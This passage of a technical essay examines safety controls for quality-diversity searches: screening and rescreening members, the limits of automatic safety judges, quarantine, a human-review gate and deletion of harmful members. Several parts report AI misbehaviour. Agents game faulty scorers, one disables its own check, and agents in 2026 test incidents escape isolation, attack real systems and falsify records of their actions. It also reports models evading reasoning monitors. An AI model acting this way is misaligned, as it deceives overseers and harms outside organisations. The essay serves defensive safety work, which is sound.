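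Admitting candidates to the archive first and retesting them later is less suitable for safety, because a harmful agent might do damage while it waits for its next test, whereas an overrated robot does not. A reasonable compromise would be to check candidates strictly before they run and keep rechecking those that are stored, though the search could lose some stepping stones.

An average can also hide a rare fault. An agent that leaks a file in one run out of 50 has an excellent average, and five retests would miss the fault 90% of the time. The operator would need 149 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. *Benchmark tasks for Quality-Diversity applied to Uncertain domains* (2023) includes an artificial task with a rare, extreme outcome, where testing each candidate a few times did worse than testing it once. For safety, the operator should act on the worst result in a member's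 history rather than the mean.

Noise can also put a member in the wrong cell. The same study found that on a 100-by-100 grid with strong noise in the descriptors, most estimates based on fewer than 100 measurements would land in the wrong cell. An inspector who reads only the cells with dangerous-sounding labels could therefore miss a dangerous member in a cell with a harmless label.

### What to do about repeated attempts

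Research on lucky elites suggests that an operator should rescreen stored members as well as screen new ones. If a screen's errors were independent between checks, a harmful member with a 10% chance of passing each check would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing three. If the screen correctly passed 95% of harmless members at each check, about 14% of them would still be flagged at least once in three checks, so the operator should examine flagged members more closely instead of deleting them automatically.

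Running the same screen on the same file again may return the same answer, so a useful second check needs a newer screen, a different screen or a changed input. Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, found that language models sometimes changed their safety verdicts when an answer was translated or reworded without changing its meaning. They point out that an attacker could exploit this. An inspector could also use it, by screening several rewordings of a prompt and sending the prompt to a person if the verdicts differ.

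In Adaptive-Sampling, an older method for noisy searches, a newcomer can replace an elite only after the search has tested the newcomer as many times as the elite. A similar rule for safety would require a newcomer to pass as many checks as the member it would replace. Otherwise a harmful candidate that has passed one check could displace a harmless one that has passed five.

Using two screens helps if they fail on different things. If two independent screens each pass 10% of harmful variants, only 1% would pass both, and the chance that at least one of 20 harmful variants gets through would fall from 88% to 18%. But safety classifiers seem to share many of their failures. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, three of the judges were right on 51% to 59% of items overall, but on only 17% to 30% of the items that every other judge got wrong. On some topics, the judges agreed almost unanimously and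 were mostly wrong.

A second classifier that reads the same text may therefore add less than calculated. For a program, a more independent check would be to run it in a sandbox and record which files and network addresses it tries to access. For a molecule, the check might be a toxicity prediction based on different data.

At least one screen should also stay hidden from the search. *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested two versions of one attack, an ordinary one and one that used a judge's scores to improve itself. It then measured how well a classifier called JailJudge could tell harmful answers from harmless ones, on a scale where 0.5 equals guessing and 1 is perfect. JailJudge scored 0.64 on answers from the ordinary version and 0.48 on answers from the version that used judge scores.

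The operator should also count rejections by cell and by parent, which is easy if the log includes rejected candidates. If 19 of the last 20 candidates for a cell were flagged and the twentieth passed, the operator should be suspicious of the one that passed. At 95% specificity, a harmless cell would normally produce about one flag in 20 candidates, whereas a harmful one would produce about 18.

The count can also set a limit on automated screening. Suppose the combined screens pass 1% of harmful variants and the operator will accept at most a 5% chance that a harmful variant passes in any one cell. Five harmful attempts bring that chance to 4.9%, so after five rejections a person should review the next candidate for that cell, regardless of the screening results. The limit depends on an estimated error rate, so an operator who is unsure of that rate should choose a lower limit.

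### How far automatic judges can be trusted

These calculations need error rates, and the published ones vary widely. Samvelyan and colleagues report that four of the Rainbow Teaming researchers labeled the same 100 pairs of prompts and answers without knowing the automatic judges' ratings. The researchers agreed with one another 83% of the time, with GPT-4 81% of the time, and with Llama Guard 78% of the time. GPT-4 and Llama Guard agreed with each other on 79% of the pairs.

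Some of this agreement is chance. People called about 70% of the answers unsafe, so two people labeling at random at that rate would agree 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of the time. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the most that would be possible:

κ = (0.83 − 0.58) / (1 − 0.58) ≈ 0.60.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The same rough calculation gives 0.56 for GPT-4 and 0.44 for Llama Guard, a wider gap than the one between 81% and 78%.

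Newer judges do better on ordinary test sets. In *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025), which tests models that process sound and images, five language models voted on whether answers were harmful, and their majority matched the human majority on 92% of 500 answers. *Chain of Risk* (2026) compared two small commercial models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini Flash 3, with three people on 80 samples. The models agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another.

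| Source | Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samvelyan and colleagues | people with people | 83% | about 0.60 (calculated here) |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | GPT-4 with people | 81% | about 0.56 (calculated here) |
| Samvelyan and colleagues | Llama Guard with people | 78% | about 0.44 (calculated here) |
| *SARSteer* | one model with people | 90.8% | 0.81 |
| *Omni-SafetyBench* | vote of five models with people | 92.2% | 0.82 |
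| *Chain of Risk* | models with people, final answers | not given here | 0.74 |

The rows come from different test sets, so they don't form a strict ranking. They also cover answers that nobody selected for being hard to judge.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* reports much worse results for automated judges. It collected answers produced by five attacks on four models, kept those that one judge had marked as harmful, and had people label 6,642 of them. People considered only 1,437 harmful. On a balanced selection, four other judges performed only slightly better than chance.

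That result probably exaggerates the weakness of a current screen, because the four judges were specialized classifiers from 2024 and another judge had already wrongly flagged every harmless item in the test. Still, a search resembles an attack more than it resembles an ordinary test set, so an operator should not assume that 92% agreement will carry over. The audit also cannot show how many harmful answers the first judge passed, which is the error that matters most for an archive, because people labeled only the answers that judge had flagged.

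A model's reliability as a judge also depends on the kind of harm. Vishnubhotla and colleagues compared six language models as judges and found them more reliable on overt harm, such as violence, than on advice about regulated subjects, such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labeled most of the regulated advice unsafe, while the other judges mostly accepted it. The same archive could therefore appear mostly safe or mostly unsafe depending on which model inspected it.

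Their results also show that raw agreement is a poor measure when one verdict dominates. On regulated advice, a judge called Command-A gave the same safety verdict across languages 98.7% of the time. After correction for chance, its consistency was only 0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect. It called nearly everything safe, so the rare unsafe verdicts had almost no effect on the percentage. In an archive with 1% harmful members, a judge that always answered "safe" would be 99% accurate.

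The automatic evaluator in the cybersecurity version of Rainbow Teaming made the opposite error, calling every prompt malicious when human experts agreed on only 80% to 94%. The search had used the same evaluation method to choose its prompts, so a perfect score was expected. An operator should therefore never judge an archive only with the tool that selected its members, and should have people label a few hundred of them to measure the automatic screen's errors.

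### Harms that the descriptors leave out

An inspector can read every cell label and still miss a harm that no label covers. Samvelyan and colleagues list their fixed, predefined categories as a limitation. The inspector therefore needs to examine the archive's members in ways that the search did not.

One way is to group the archive's entries after the run by features the search didn't use. Reviewers can sort prompts by meaning, programs by the libraries they load, and agents by the tools they use. If the search sorted molecules by their number of atoms, reviewers can sort them again by predicted toxicity. Using toxicity only for inspection avoids giving the search toxic cells to fill.

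Suppose the new features divide 100 members into 20 groups of five, and all five harmful members fall into the same group. Reading one member from each group will always find a harmful one, whereas 20 random picks would miss all five 32% of the time. If the five were in five different groups, reading one member per group would miss them all 33% of the time. Grouping is therefore hardly worse than random sampling when the features are unrelated to harm. However, the groups must be small and consistent, or a reader will have the same problem as with the mixed species that Shelar and Desell found in their toxicity searches.

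Reading alone may not reveal what a program or agent can do. An operator can also give agents tests unrelated to the search's goal and compare their results with the first agent's. Shao and colleagues found the fall in refusals described earlier, which a coding benchmark would not have shown, by sending harmful requests to an agent that had practiced only ordinary programming.

Some faults appear only in long runs. Sheth and colleagues describe an OpenClaw agent that was instructed to ask before acting on a user's email. When its working memory filled up, the software shortened the record and dropped that instruction, and the agent began deleting messages. A five-minute test would probably have missed this fault. Sheth and colleagues also warn that components that are safe separately can cause harm together, so agents that will share tools or messages need some tests as a group.

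*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning and can better control what their written reasoning shows. A clean reasoning log is therefore weak evidence that an agent is harmless.

Running such tests on every member is impractical, but the lineage record can help inspectors decide where to begin. If 400 of 1,000 members descend from one early agent, its code is worth checking early because any flaw in it may have spread to all 400, which may be scattered over the whole map.

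Older members have had more time to reproduce, so a large family is not suspicious in itself. A harmful change may also have come after the founder, so a founder that passes inspection does not clear its descendants. After checking the founder, the inspector can go to the first member of each large branch and read only what changed from its parent. This is much quicker than reading whole agents, because most of their code is unchanged.

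The record also helps an inspector who finds a harmful member trace the harm back to where it began. In a lineage of 16 agents whose last member has a flaw, the inspector can test one near the middle. If that agent has the flaw, the harmful change came in that agent or earlier, and if not, it came later. Repeating this finds the first flawed agent in four tests, provided no agent lost the flaw after its lineage acquired it. The inspector then needs to check all other descendants of that first agent, including those in cells with harmless names.

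## How can a suspect member be quarantined while the search goes on?

An inspection usually leaves some members that look dangerous but that nobody has had time to judge. Deleting them at once destroys evidence and perhaps a useful stepping stone, while leaving them alone lets them spread. Quarantine keeps a suspect member but limits what people and programs can do with it. No published quality-diversity search appears to do this for safety. Researchers have documented separate pieces, such as a second archive for solutions that break the rules and a gate that holds back suspicious changes, but combining them into a quarantine is an inference.

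### Three separate permissions

A quarantine can control whether people may read a member, whether the member may run, and whether the search may use it as a parent. The operator should decide each separately, because different members are dangerous in different ways.

| Suspect member | May people read it? | May it run? | May it be a parent? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack prompt from a red-teaming search | only named reviewers | yes, against a test chatbot | yes |
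| Toxic molecule from a search for medicines | as few people as possible | only in simulation | no |
| Coding agent that tampers with files | yes, any reviewer | only in tested isolation | no |

A red-teaming search is meant to produce attack prompts. When the target is a chatbot, running a prompt only means sending it to the chatbot and keeping the answers in restricted storage, so the main risk is that someone copies the prompt. Running it is riskier if the target is an agent with tools, as in *T-MAP*, and those tools should have access only to dummy accounts and files.

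Calculating a toxic molecule's properties is safe, but anyone who reads its design could try to make it. Designs derived from it would probably include other toxic molecules, some of them worse. The coding agent is dangerous to run, and reviewers need to read its code to find out what it does.

The permissions also depend on one another. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a parent builds the new feature into a copy of its own code, so an agent barred from running cannot be a parent. In Rainbow Teaming, the Mutator has to read a prompt to rewrite it, so a prompt allowed to be a parent must stay readable to at least one model. Agents in the *Hyperagents* system can read the whole archive, so barring a suspect from being a parent does little unless the operator also moves its files out of their reach.

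A member often becomes suspect in the middle of a run, when it already has descendants and the search may be testing more of its children. The operator can stop those tests and put all known descendants under the same restrictions as the suspect until someone has checked them. The rest of the archive can keep breeding.

The operator must also decide what happens to the suspect's cell. If a suspect with a fitness of 0.6 stays there, a harmless candidate with a fitness of 0.3 can't replace it. Moving the suspect to a separate store lets the harmless candidate in, but it also lets in the next harmful one unless a screen rejects it.

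### A second archive for members that break the rules

The existing algorithm closest to a quarantine is FI-MAP-Elites (FI stands for "feasible-infeasible"), which keeps feasible solutions in one archive and infeasible ones in another. A solution is feasible if it satisfies every rule of the problem. Sfikas, Liapis and Yannakakis (2023) describe the algorithm in *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* and adapt it to design apartment layouts.

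1. Pick a parent from one archive, and next time from the other.
2. Mutate a copy of the parent.
3. Check the child against the rules and find its cell.
4. If the child is feasible, let it compete for that cell in the feasible archive on ordinary fitness.
5. If it is infeasible, let it compete in the infeasible archive on how close it comes to satisfying the rules.

A child can therefore end up in a different archive from its parent. In the apartment search, each room must form one connected region, certain rooms must share a wall, and interior paths must be at least half a meter wide. Fitness measures how well the room sizes match the customer's request. If the customer asked for a room of 20 square meters and the layout gives it 16, that room scores 16/20 = 0.8. A layout is feasible only if the average score over all rooms is at least 0.6.

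The system by Sfikas and colleagues shows the user only feasible layouts but lets infeasible ones continue to produce offspring. It therefore already separates permission to be shown to people from permission to be a parent, though for convenience rather than safety.

In an invented example, agents must follow four equally weighted rules: stay in their own folders, avoid the network, leave the logs alone and delete nothing that belongs to others. Agent S, the suspect, solves 70 of 100 tasks but leaves its folder and contacts the network. It therefore follows two of the four rules, for a feasibility score of 0.5. All the agents below have the same descriptor.

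- S enters the infeasible archive, where the occupant of its cell follows only one rule and scores 0.25. S takes the cell. The 70 solved tasks count for nothing here.
- In the feasible archive, the matching cell holds agent H, which follows all the rules and solves 40 tasks. S does not affect it.
- When the infeasible archive next supplies a parent, the search picks S. Its child T no longer contacts the network and scores 0.75, so T replaces S.
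- T's child U follows all four rules and solves 55 tasks. U enters the feasible archive, beats H and takes its cell.

The search has kept something useful from S that H's own descendants might never have found. It has also discarded S, so an operator who wants S as evidence must keep a separate copy.

### Where the analogy with infeasible designs breaks down

FI-MAP-Elites breeds infeasible members because they help the search, and this is harmless when the members are apartment layouts. When the members are agents, the search has to run every child of a suspect to score it. If a single run could do serious harm, the chance of a better descendant does not justify breeding the suspect.

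Alternating between archives can also give a suspect far more children. Suppose the feasible archive holds 99 members and the infeasible one holds a single suspect. Uniform choice among all 100 would make the suspect a parent 1% of the time, but alternation makes it a parent half the time. An operator who copied the algorithm would need to pick parents from the infeasible archive much less often.

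How close a candidate comes to meeting every constraint matters less for hazards than for buildings. An apartment layout missing one door is nearly usable, but a molecule that passes nine toxicity tests and fails the tenth may still be lethal.

Scoring suspects by how many checks they pass also breeds them toward passing the checks. U's feasibility score is the same whether it has stopped leaving its folder or now leaves it in a way that the check does not detect. An operator who breeds from suspects should therefore keep one screen out of the scoring, to be used as a separate test, and have a person examine any descendant of a suspect before it enters the main archive.

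A different design keeps solutions that break rules in the same grid and uses the size of each violation as a descriptor. In *Evaluating MAP-Elites on Constrained Optimization Problems*, Fioravanzo and Iacca (2019) gave each rule its own axis, divided into five classes from no violation to a large one. They tested this on 18 standard mathematical problems to see how much performance a designer could gain by relaxing a rule. The basic version could not match the best specialized algorithms on all the problems, but it did map the trade-offs between performance and rule violations.

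Such a map could help a safety reviewer. If agents that contact the network score much higher than those that don't, the reviewer knows that selecting for score will favor breaking that rule. But the map works badly as a quarantine. With four rules that each set a limit, and five bins for each rule, the grid has 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 cells. Only one is free of violations, so once the grid is full, uniform selection would pick a rule-breaking parent 624 times out of 625.

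### What a ban on breeding costs

The strictest alternative is a minimal criterion, a condition that a candidate must meet to enter the archive. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine discards any agent that doesn't compile or can no longer edit code. A minimal criterion for safety would reject every candidate that fails the screen, so there would be nothing to quarantine.

This can keep the search from finding good robots, as the three-by-three grid shows. Suppose a minimum speed of 10 stands in for a safety rule. Robot F breaks the rule because it moves at 5, but it is the parent of G, the fastest robot of all.

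| Treatment of F | Cells filled in the main archive | Best speed |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 5 | 90 |
| Second archive, F may be a parent | 4 | 90 |
| Second archive, F may not be a parent | 3 | 60 |
| Minimal criterion, search discards F | 3 | 60 |

Forbidding F to breed reduces coverage as much as discarding it, because either choice cuts the path to G, but quarantine keeps F available for study. The example probably exaggerates the loss, since in a real search some other parent might lead to G. Nobody appears to have measured how much coverage a niche search loses when it bars members for safety.

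A search with a minimal criterion can also fail to start if no initial member meets it. Sfikas and colleagues began with 100 partly random layouts, all of which might have broken some rule. They ran the two-archive search until feasible layouts filled at least 1% of their grid, and then began the interactive session. An operator who wants a strict ban should therefore supply some safe members at the start.

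Repair can preserve part of a suspect member's benefit. After each random change to a layout, the apartment search runs a scripted repair that adds missing rooms or reconnects broken ones, which makes infeasible children less likely. A search for coding agents could similarly strip network calls from new code before running it. If a suspect is valuable, a person could copy its useful idea into a new member without the dangerous part. These last two uses are inferred from the apartment search.

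### A working gate: the Infinity Machine

Most searches have no step that holds a promising but suspicious candidate for a person to review. *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) describes a search that has one. The Infinity Machine is an AI research agent that an independent researcher built and ran on a range of scientific and engineering problems in October 2026. It searches for solutions to those problems and can also propose changes to itself, but this step applies only to the changes to itself.

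Ganesan divides the system into a genome and a kernel. The genome contains what the system may change, including its prompts, tools, skills and notes. The kernel contains the scoring programs, hidden test data, archive, budget and policy, and no agent can write to it. Anything that would let the system alter its own score belongs in the kernel.

A proposed change goes through these steps.

1. A language model called the meta agent studies recent runs and proposes one edit to the genome. It must state the evidence for the edit and predict which problems it will fix.
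2. The kernel checks the edit against a fixed policy. It rejects an edit that touches anything outside the genome, alters a kernel file by even one byte, or changes more than 12 files.
3. The kernel tests the edited system on two groups of tasks. The "held-in" group has three programming tasks, such as planning a short route, and the "held-out" group has two others.
4. The kernel rejects the edit if either group's score falls by more than 0.03, a margin that allows for random noise. It also rejects the edit if the new version costs more than 1.5 times as much to run as the current one.
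5. If the score rises by more than 0.3, the kernel parks the edit for human review instead of activating it.

The kernel also keeps every version with its ancestry, so the operator can roll back to an earlier one. The policy check comes before the edited system runs, which is good for safety.

Suppose an edit changes five files, all in the genome, and raises the held-in score from 0.50 to 0.85. The held-out score falls from 0.60 to 0.58, and the cost of the tests rises from $2.50 to $3.00. The edit passes the policy check. The held-out loss of 0.02 is within the noise band, and the cost ratio is 3.00 / 2.50 = 1.2, below the limit. But the held-in gain of 0.35 is large enough that the gate parks the edit, and the old version stays in use until a person decides. The gain may be a real advance, or it may come from a trick, as when a Darwin Gödel Machine agent earned a perfect score by disabling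 its own check.

If the same edit had reached only 0.79, the gain would have been 0.29 and the gate would have activated it without review. Small changes can also add up if the gate compares each edit only with the version just before it. Three edits could each raise the cost by half, making the system about 3.4 times as expensive. Ten edits could each lower the held-out score by 0.03, for a total loss of 0.30. Comparing every edit with a fixed early version as well would reveal this drift.

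The gate graded only one self-written change in the reported runs, a set of four pieces of advice that the system had drawn from its own earlier work. The change raised the held-in score from 0.927 to 0.944 and left the held-out score at 1.000, but the gate rejected it because the cost was 2.02 times as high. Since the scores were already so high, no edit could have gained more than 0.3, so the rule about human review could not have applied. All the system's research results came from its original genome.

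The gate also does not test for harm, since it measures only performance, cost and which files have changed. An operator could add safety tests to the held-out group, such as harmful requests that the system should refuse. The operator would then need to set the noise band carefully, because with a margin of 0.03, a drop in refusals from 99% to 96% would count as noise.

### When the score itself is wrong

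The search for research solutions ran outside the gate, and there Ganesan found four cases in which agents exploited a faulty scoring program.

- **A smaller adding machine.** The task was to build the smallest neural network that can add two ten-digit numbers. An agent turned four of the network's five adjustable numbers into fixed constants and reported a network with one parameter.
- **A failed quantum code.** A formula gave partial credit for near misses. An object that was not a valid code scored 0.8127, above the 0.80 of the best confirmed code.
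- **Impossible planets.** Agents searched telescope data for the dips in starlight that planets cause. They claimed dips of 500% to 1,200%, although a planet can't block more than all of a star's light.
- **Unlimited claims.** After Ganesan tightened the rules, an agent noted that one-time dips still earned credit without a cap. It submitted 240 of them.

These tricks usually appeared within a single round of the search. They also affected breeding, since the search favors parents with high scores. Of 104 recorded runs, 39 beat their parent's score, and in 8 of those the gain came partly or wholly from a scoring program that Ganesan later fixed. When an operator finds such a fault, every member the faulty program scored is suspect until a corrected program rescores it. The Infinity Machine now stores the raw output of its tests and recalculates scores from it, so correcting a score range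 doesn't require another run.

In two of the four cases, the agents had described the trick openly in their notes or messages before Ganesan noticed it in the scores. Ganesan concludes that detecting gaming by reading the notebooks takes little effort, and credits hidden test data and deliberate attempts to fool the scoring programs with keeping the results trustworthy. Hidden data was not enough by itself, since the list of impossible planets scored 77.5 on it until a stricter program rescored the list at 21.75.

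A fifth fault had nothing to do with gaming. In three runs, the system chose its own problem and wrote its own scoring program without human help. One run tried to sort 31 numbers with as few comparisons as possible, where the record was 180. The agent that set up the task entered the ends of the scoring range in the wrong order, so the score was

(comparisons − 175) / (186 − 175).

A poor solution with 186 comparisons therefore scored 1.0, while the record scored 0.455 and a new record of 179 would have scored 0.364. The search would have counted the new record as a regression and left it out of the final report.

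Three automatic checks had replaced human approval, and none caught that the score was reversed. The kernel ran the scoring program on examples with known answers. An auditing agent wrote 23 invalid solutions to try to fool the program, which rejected them all. Another agent independently checked the final result. These checks showed that the program recognized valid solutions, but not that it scored better ones higher. The audit did help in another run, where it showed that the system was about to try to beat an outdated record. The reversed score did no damage only because no agent found a solution with 179 comparisons or submitted one with more than 180.

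The same error in a quarantine could be much worse. If someone reversed the feasibility score in a two-archive search, selection in the infeasible archive would favor members that break more rules. Ganesan suggests checking that better examples score higher. For a safety score, the operator could test pairs of known members and confirm that the safer one always scores higher.

### The safeguards in Hyperagents

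Zhang and colleagues faced a harder version of the problem in *Hyperagents*, because their agents could rewrite the procedure that generates new agents. They ran all agent-written code in containers with a restricted workspace, no general access to outside networks, and limits on time, memory and computing power. They withheld the final test tasks from the agents, although they acknowledge this does not stop agents from gaming the training tasks. They logged every prompt, tool call, output, code change and failure, had people oversee the experiments, and published the logs for others to audit.

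Zhang and colleagues kept parent selection and evaluation fixed in their main experiments. They say this improved both stability and safety but limits self-improvement, and they suggest lifting the restriction in future work. If that happens, an agent that can rewrite parent selection can also remove a rule that bars suspects from being chosen as parents, so that rule would have to stay in a protected kernel like Ganesan's.

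Zhang and colleagues warn that self-modifying systems could evolve far faster than people can audit or understand them, and that present safeguards may become strained or infeasible as the systems grow more capable. In their experiments, five runs of 100 iterations produced about 500 new agents, and a reviewer who spent half an hour on each would need 250 hours. Human review can therefore serve as a quarantine only if few members need it, or if the search slows down to wait for reviewers.

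### Isolation has to be tested

Restricting a suspect member to isolated runs is only as safe as the isolation itself. In 2026, several groups of agents reached real systems from tests that their operators had believed were isolated.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Researchers from the independent evaluator METR and from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, examined the incident at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart. About 1,200 of them still exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test's scoring program worked. In roughly 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues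 evaluated, agents had falsified parts of the record of their own actions on a small scale.

In the same month, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organizations during tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but they did. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as the fictional target and deleted some of the company's records.

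Anthropic had found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, but that scan missed a fourth incident. Anthropic reported in September that a later search of about 481 million transcripts found no others of similar severity. An operator who has seen no escape may not have looked in the right place.

An operator who deliberately gives an agent internet access still needs to limit what it can do there. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Claude Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorized actions on the live internet.

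Anthropic has since made its monitoring more thorough and hardened the environments where it trains and tests models. Outside partners must now meet certain requirements before they run unreleased models without the usual cyber safeguards. Anthropic's pre-release tests now include a hacking exercise that can't be solved inside the permitted area, to see whether a model goes outside it.

An agent's isolation still needs to be tested even when its written reasoning is monitored. When Anthropic tried new monitors on the old transcripts, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behavior. Monitors that read the reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because they also accepted the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation.

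According to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026), labs can no longer guarantee that agents will stay inside their test environments, and researchers say better security controls alone will not prevent such incidents. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented its own four incidents, but it calls secure infrastructure only one of several necessary layers of defense.

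The operator of a quality-diversity search could test isolation with a harmless program that attempts what a suspect must not do. This test is an inference from the incidents. The program would try to contact a computer that the operator owns, write outside its folder, and leave a message for another agent. The message matters because the OpenAI agents were supposed to be isolated from one another as well as from outside systems. Every attempt should fail. The operator should repeat the test before each run and after any change to the settings, because a pass applies only to the setup that was tested.

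A record with no escapes is limited evidence of safety. If 1 run in 100 led to an escape, 300 runs would still pass without one about 5% of the time, since 0.99^300 ≈ 0.05. Three hundred runs without an escape cannot rule out a rate of 1%, which would mean about 100 escapes in a search of 10,000 runs. Later agents may also be better at escaping than earlier ones, in which case the earlier record would be little guide to their behavior.

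If an environment fails an isolation test, the operator should halt the search and treat as suspect every agent that has run there since the last successful test. The operator can identify those agents only if the log records where and when each one ran.

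## When should a member be discarded, and does that remove its influence?

Quarantine gives reviewers time, but eventually they have to decide whether to keep or delete a harmful member. Deletion often achieves less than an operator expects, because the search may find the same thing again, the member's descendants may carry its flaw, and copies may survive elsewhere. Studies of self-modifying agents and agent memory document surviving flaws and copies. Nobody appears to have measured rediscovery in a niche archive or published criteria for discarding its members, so what follows on those two points is inferred from how the algorithms work.

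### What a harmful member is still worth

Investigators may need a harmful member as evidence, since a written description can leave out a detail that later matters. Because Zhang and colleagues still had the code change of one Darwin Gödel Machine agent, they could show how it had cheated to get a perfect score. The same agent would also be a good test case for any new check for imaginary tool calls. If the agent passes, the new check has the old weakness.

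Attack prompts are also training data. Training a chatbot on the archives from Samvelyan and colleagues made it refuse nearly all similar attacks, but a new search still found others that worked. A developer would therefore want to keep the old prompts for training the next version.

A harmful member may also be a stepping stone. In the main run of the Darwin Gödel Machine, agent 24 led to a burst of further innovations.

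The operator has to weigh these uses against the harm the member could do by leaking, running or breeding. A working quarantine stops it from running and breeding, so the main remaining risk is a leak. The operator can then ask how bad a leak would be, and whether anyone still needs the full content rather than a note describing it.

| Decision | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the content under restriction | someone has a current use for it, and a leak would do limited harm | an agent that cheats on its own test |
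| Keep a hash and a short description | the use has ended, or the description serves it nearly as well | the fortieth prompt that relies on the same trick |
| Destroy the content and record only the removal | a leak could do severe harm, and no defense depends on the content | the design of a highly toxic molecule |

Near-duplicates are the easiest members to discard. If 40 prompts rely on one trick, three of them will test a defense about as well as all 40, and the other 37 mostly add to what a thief could take. A stepping stone is also no longer needed once a harmless descendant contains its useful idea.

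Descriptions can also be dangerous. For some molecules even the name is dangerous, so the record of their removal should hold only a date, a reason and a keyed hash. Laboratories follow formal rules when they destroy dangerous viruses, but no such rules appear to exist for discarding members of an archive.

Destruction is final, so an operator who is unsure can quarantine the content and set a date for deleting it unless someone gives a written reason to keep it. Without a date, the quarantine can easily become a permanent collection of the worst things the search has found.

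Some systems hide old items instead of destroying them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of how AI agents store memories, describes one called Kumiho, which keeps every version of a memory for auditing, marks the current one, and retrieves outdated ones only on request. In a niche archive, this would prevent accidental reuse and preserve the evidence, but a thief, or an agent that can make the request itself, could still get the hidden items.

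### Why an emptied cell fills up again

Deleting a harmful member from a MAP-Elites grid removes the one thing a new harmful candidate would have had to beat. Suppose a search has 100 cells and aims at each equally often, and each attempt at the emptied cell has a 20% chance of recreating the harm. The chance per iteration is 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002. Over 2,000 iterations, the length of a typical Rainbow Teaming run, the chance that the harm returns at least once is

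1 − (1 − 0.002)^2000 ≈ 0.98.

It reaches 50% after about 350 iterations. A harmless candidate may take the cell in the meantime, and the harmful one would then have to outscore it. In a red-teaming search, the harmful one would do so because more harmful prompts score higher.

The wait may be shorter in practice because Rainbow Teaming favors cells where the current attack works poorly. If the program treats an empty cell as one of these and targets it three times as often, the chance of a return reaches 50% after about 115 iterations.

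Deletion can have a similar effect in the Darwin Gödel Machine, which divides a parent's selection weight by one plus the number of its working children. If an operator deletes a parent's only working child and the program no longer counts it, the parent's weight doubles. The parent's code and logs of failed tasks are unchanged, so the model that proposes improvements may well suggest the same change again.

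If the harmful member had displaced a harmless one, the operator can easily use the log to restore the harmless member so that the cell isn't empty. A new candidate must then outscore that member to take the cell, but a harmful candidate with a higher score can still replace it.

### Markers, blocked cells and new descriptors

A stronger remedy is a deletion marker, a record of the removal that the search checks before it stores a new member. There is a precedent in novelty search, which, as Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues explain, uses its archive of earlier solutions to measure how new a candidate is, not to supply a collection of good solutions. A search can therefore keep a record of solutions it has already found without offering them to users.

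It is difficult to decide how similar a candidate must be to a deleted member before the deletion marker blocks it. A marker that holds an exact hash fails as soon as one character changes. A marker that compares wording or behavior will catch variants, much as Rainbow Teaming's filter drops prompts too similar to their parents, but someone has to set the similarity threshold. A marker that matches too broadly would block harmless neighbors, while one that matches too narrowly would admit harmful variants. The same choice arises in archives without a grid. *Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity in Unstructured and Unbounded Spaces* notes that too large a minimum distance between members leaves little room for new solutions, while too small a distance lets poor ones in.

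Even a marker that catches only 95% of the recreated members in the example above reduces the chance that at least one goes undetected within 2,000 iterations from 98% to about 18%. But the marker needs a record to compare new candidates with, and keeping the full text of a deleted prompt would defeat the purpose of deleting it. A numerical summary is safer, though it may still reveal part of the content. A marker that compares behavior works only after the candidate has run.

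Blocking the cell is simpler. The search rejects every candidate that lands there, including variants of the discarded member, but the operator also loses all the harmless solutions in the cell. In the molecule search by Mashak and colleagues, where a cell is a count of atoms and bonds, blocking one would bar every harmless molecule with the same counts, and a similar poison with one more atom could still enter a neighboring cell. Blocking works best when nearly all logged candidates for a cell were harmful.

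The operator can also change the descriptors so that harmful and harmless members no longer share a cell. A search for coding agents might add an axis for whether an agent contacts the network. This doubles a grid of 100 cells to 200, and the operator closes the 100 cells for agents that contact the network. This preserves harmless members, but it works only for a harm that the operator can name and measure. An agent that reaches the network by an unmonitored route is still placed in an open cell. If the operator forgets to close the network cells, the search has 100 more cells to fill with agents that use the network.

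No published quality-diversity search appears to use any of these remedies for safety, so their costs are unknown.

### What happens to the descendants

Preventing a deleted member from returning does not affect the children it has already produced. For example, in a hypothetical family of seven coding agents, agent H skips a permission check.

| Agent | Parent | Has the flaw? | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
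| P | none | no | 40 |
| H | P | yes | 50 |
| J | H | yes, inherited | 55 |
| K | H | no, lost in rewriting | 52 |
| L | J | yes, inherited | 60 |
| M | J | no, lost in rewriting | 70 |
| Q | P | yes, copied after reading H's code | 45 |

The operator has at least four options, including a rollback to the archive as it stood before H.

| Remedy | Flawed agents left | Harmless agents lost | Best harmless score left |
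|---|---|---|---|
| Delete H only | J, L, Q | none | 70 |
| Delete H and all its descendants | Q | K, M | 40 |
| Delete H, re-test the other six, delete those that fail | none, if the test is perfect | none | 70 |
| Roll back to P | none | K, M | 40 |

Deleting only H leaves three flawed agents in place. Deleting H's whole family also removes the best agent and still leaves Q, which is not related to H. The operator can find Q only if the lineage record also lists what each agent read.

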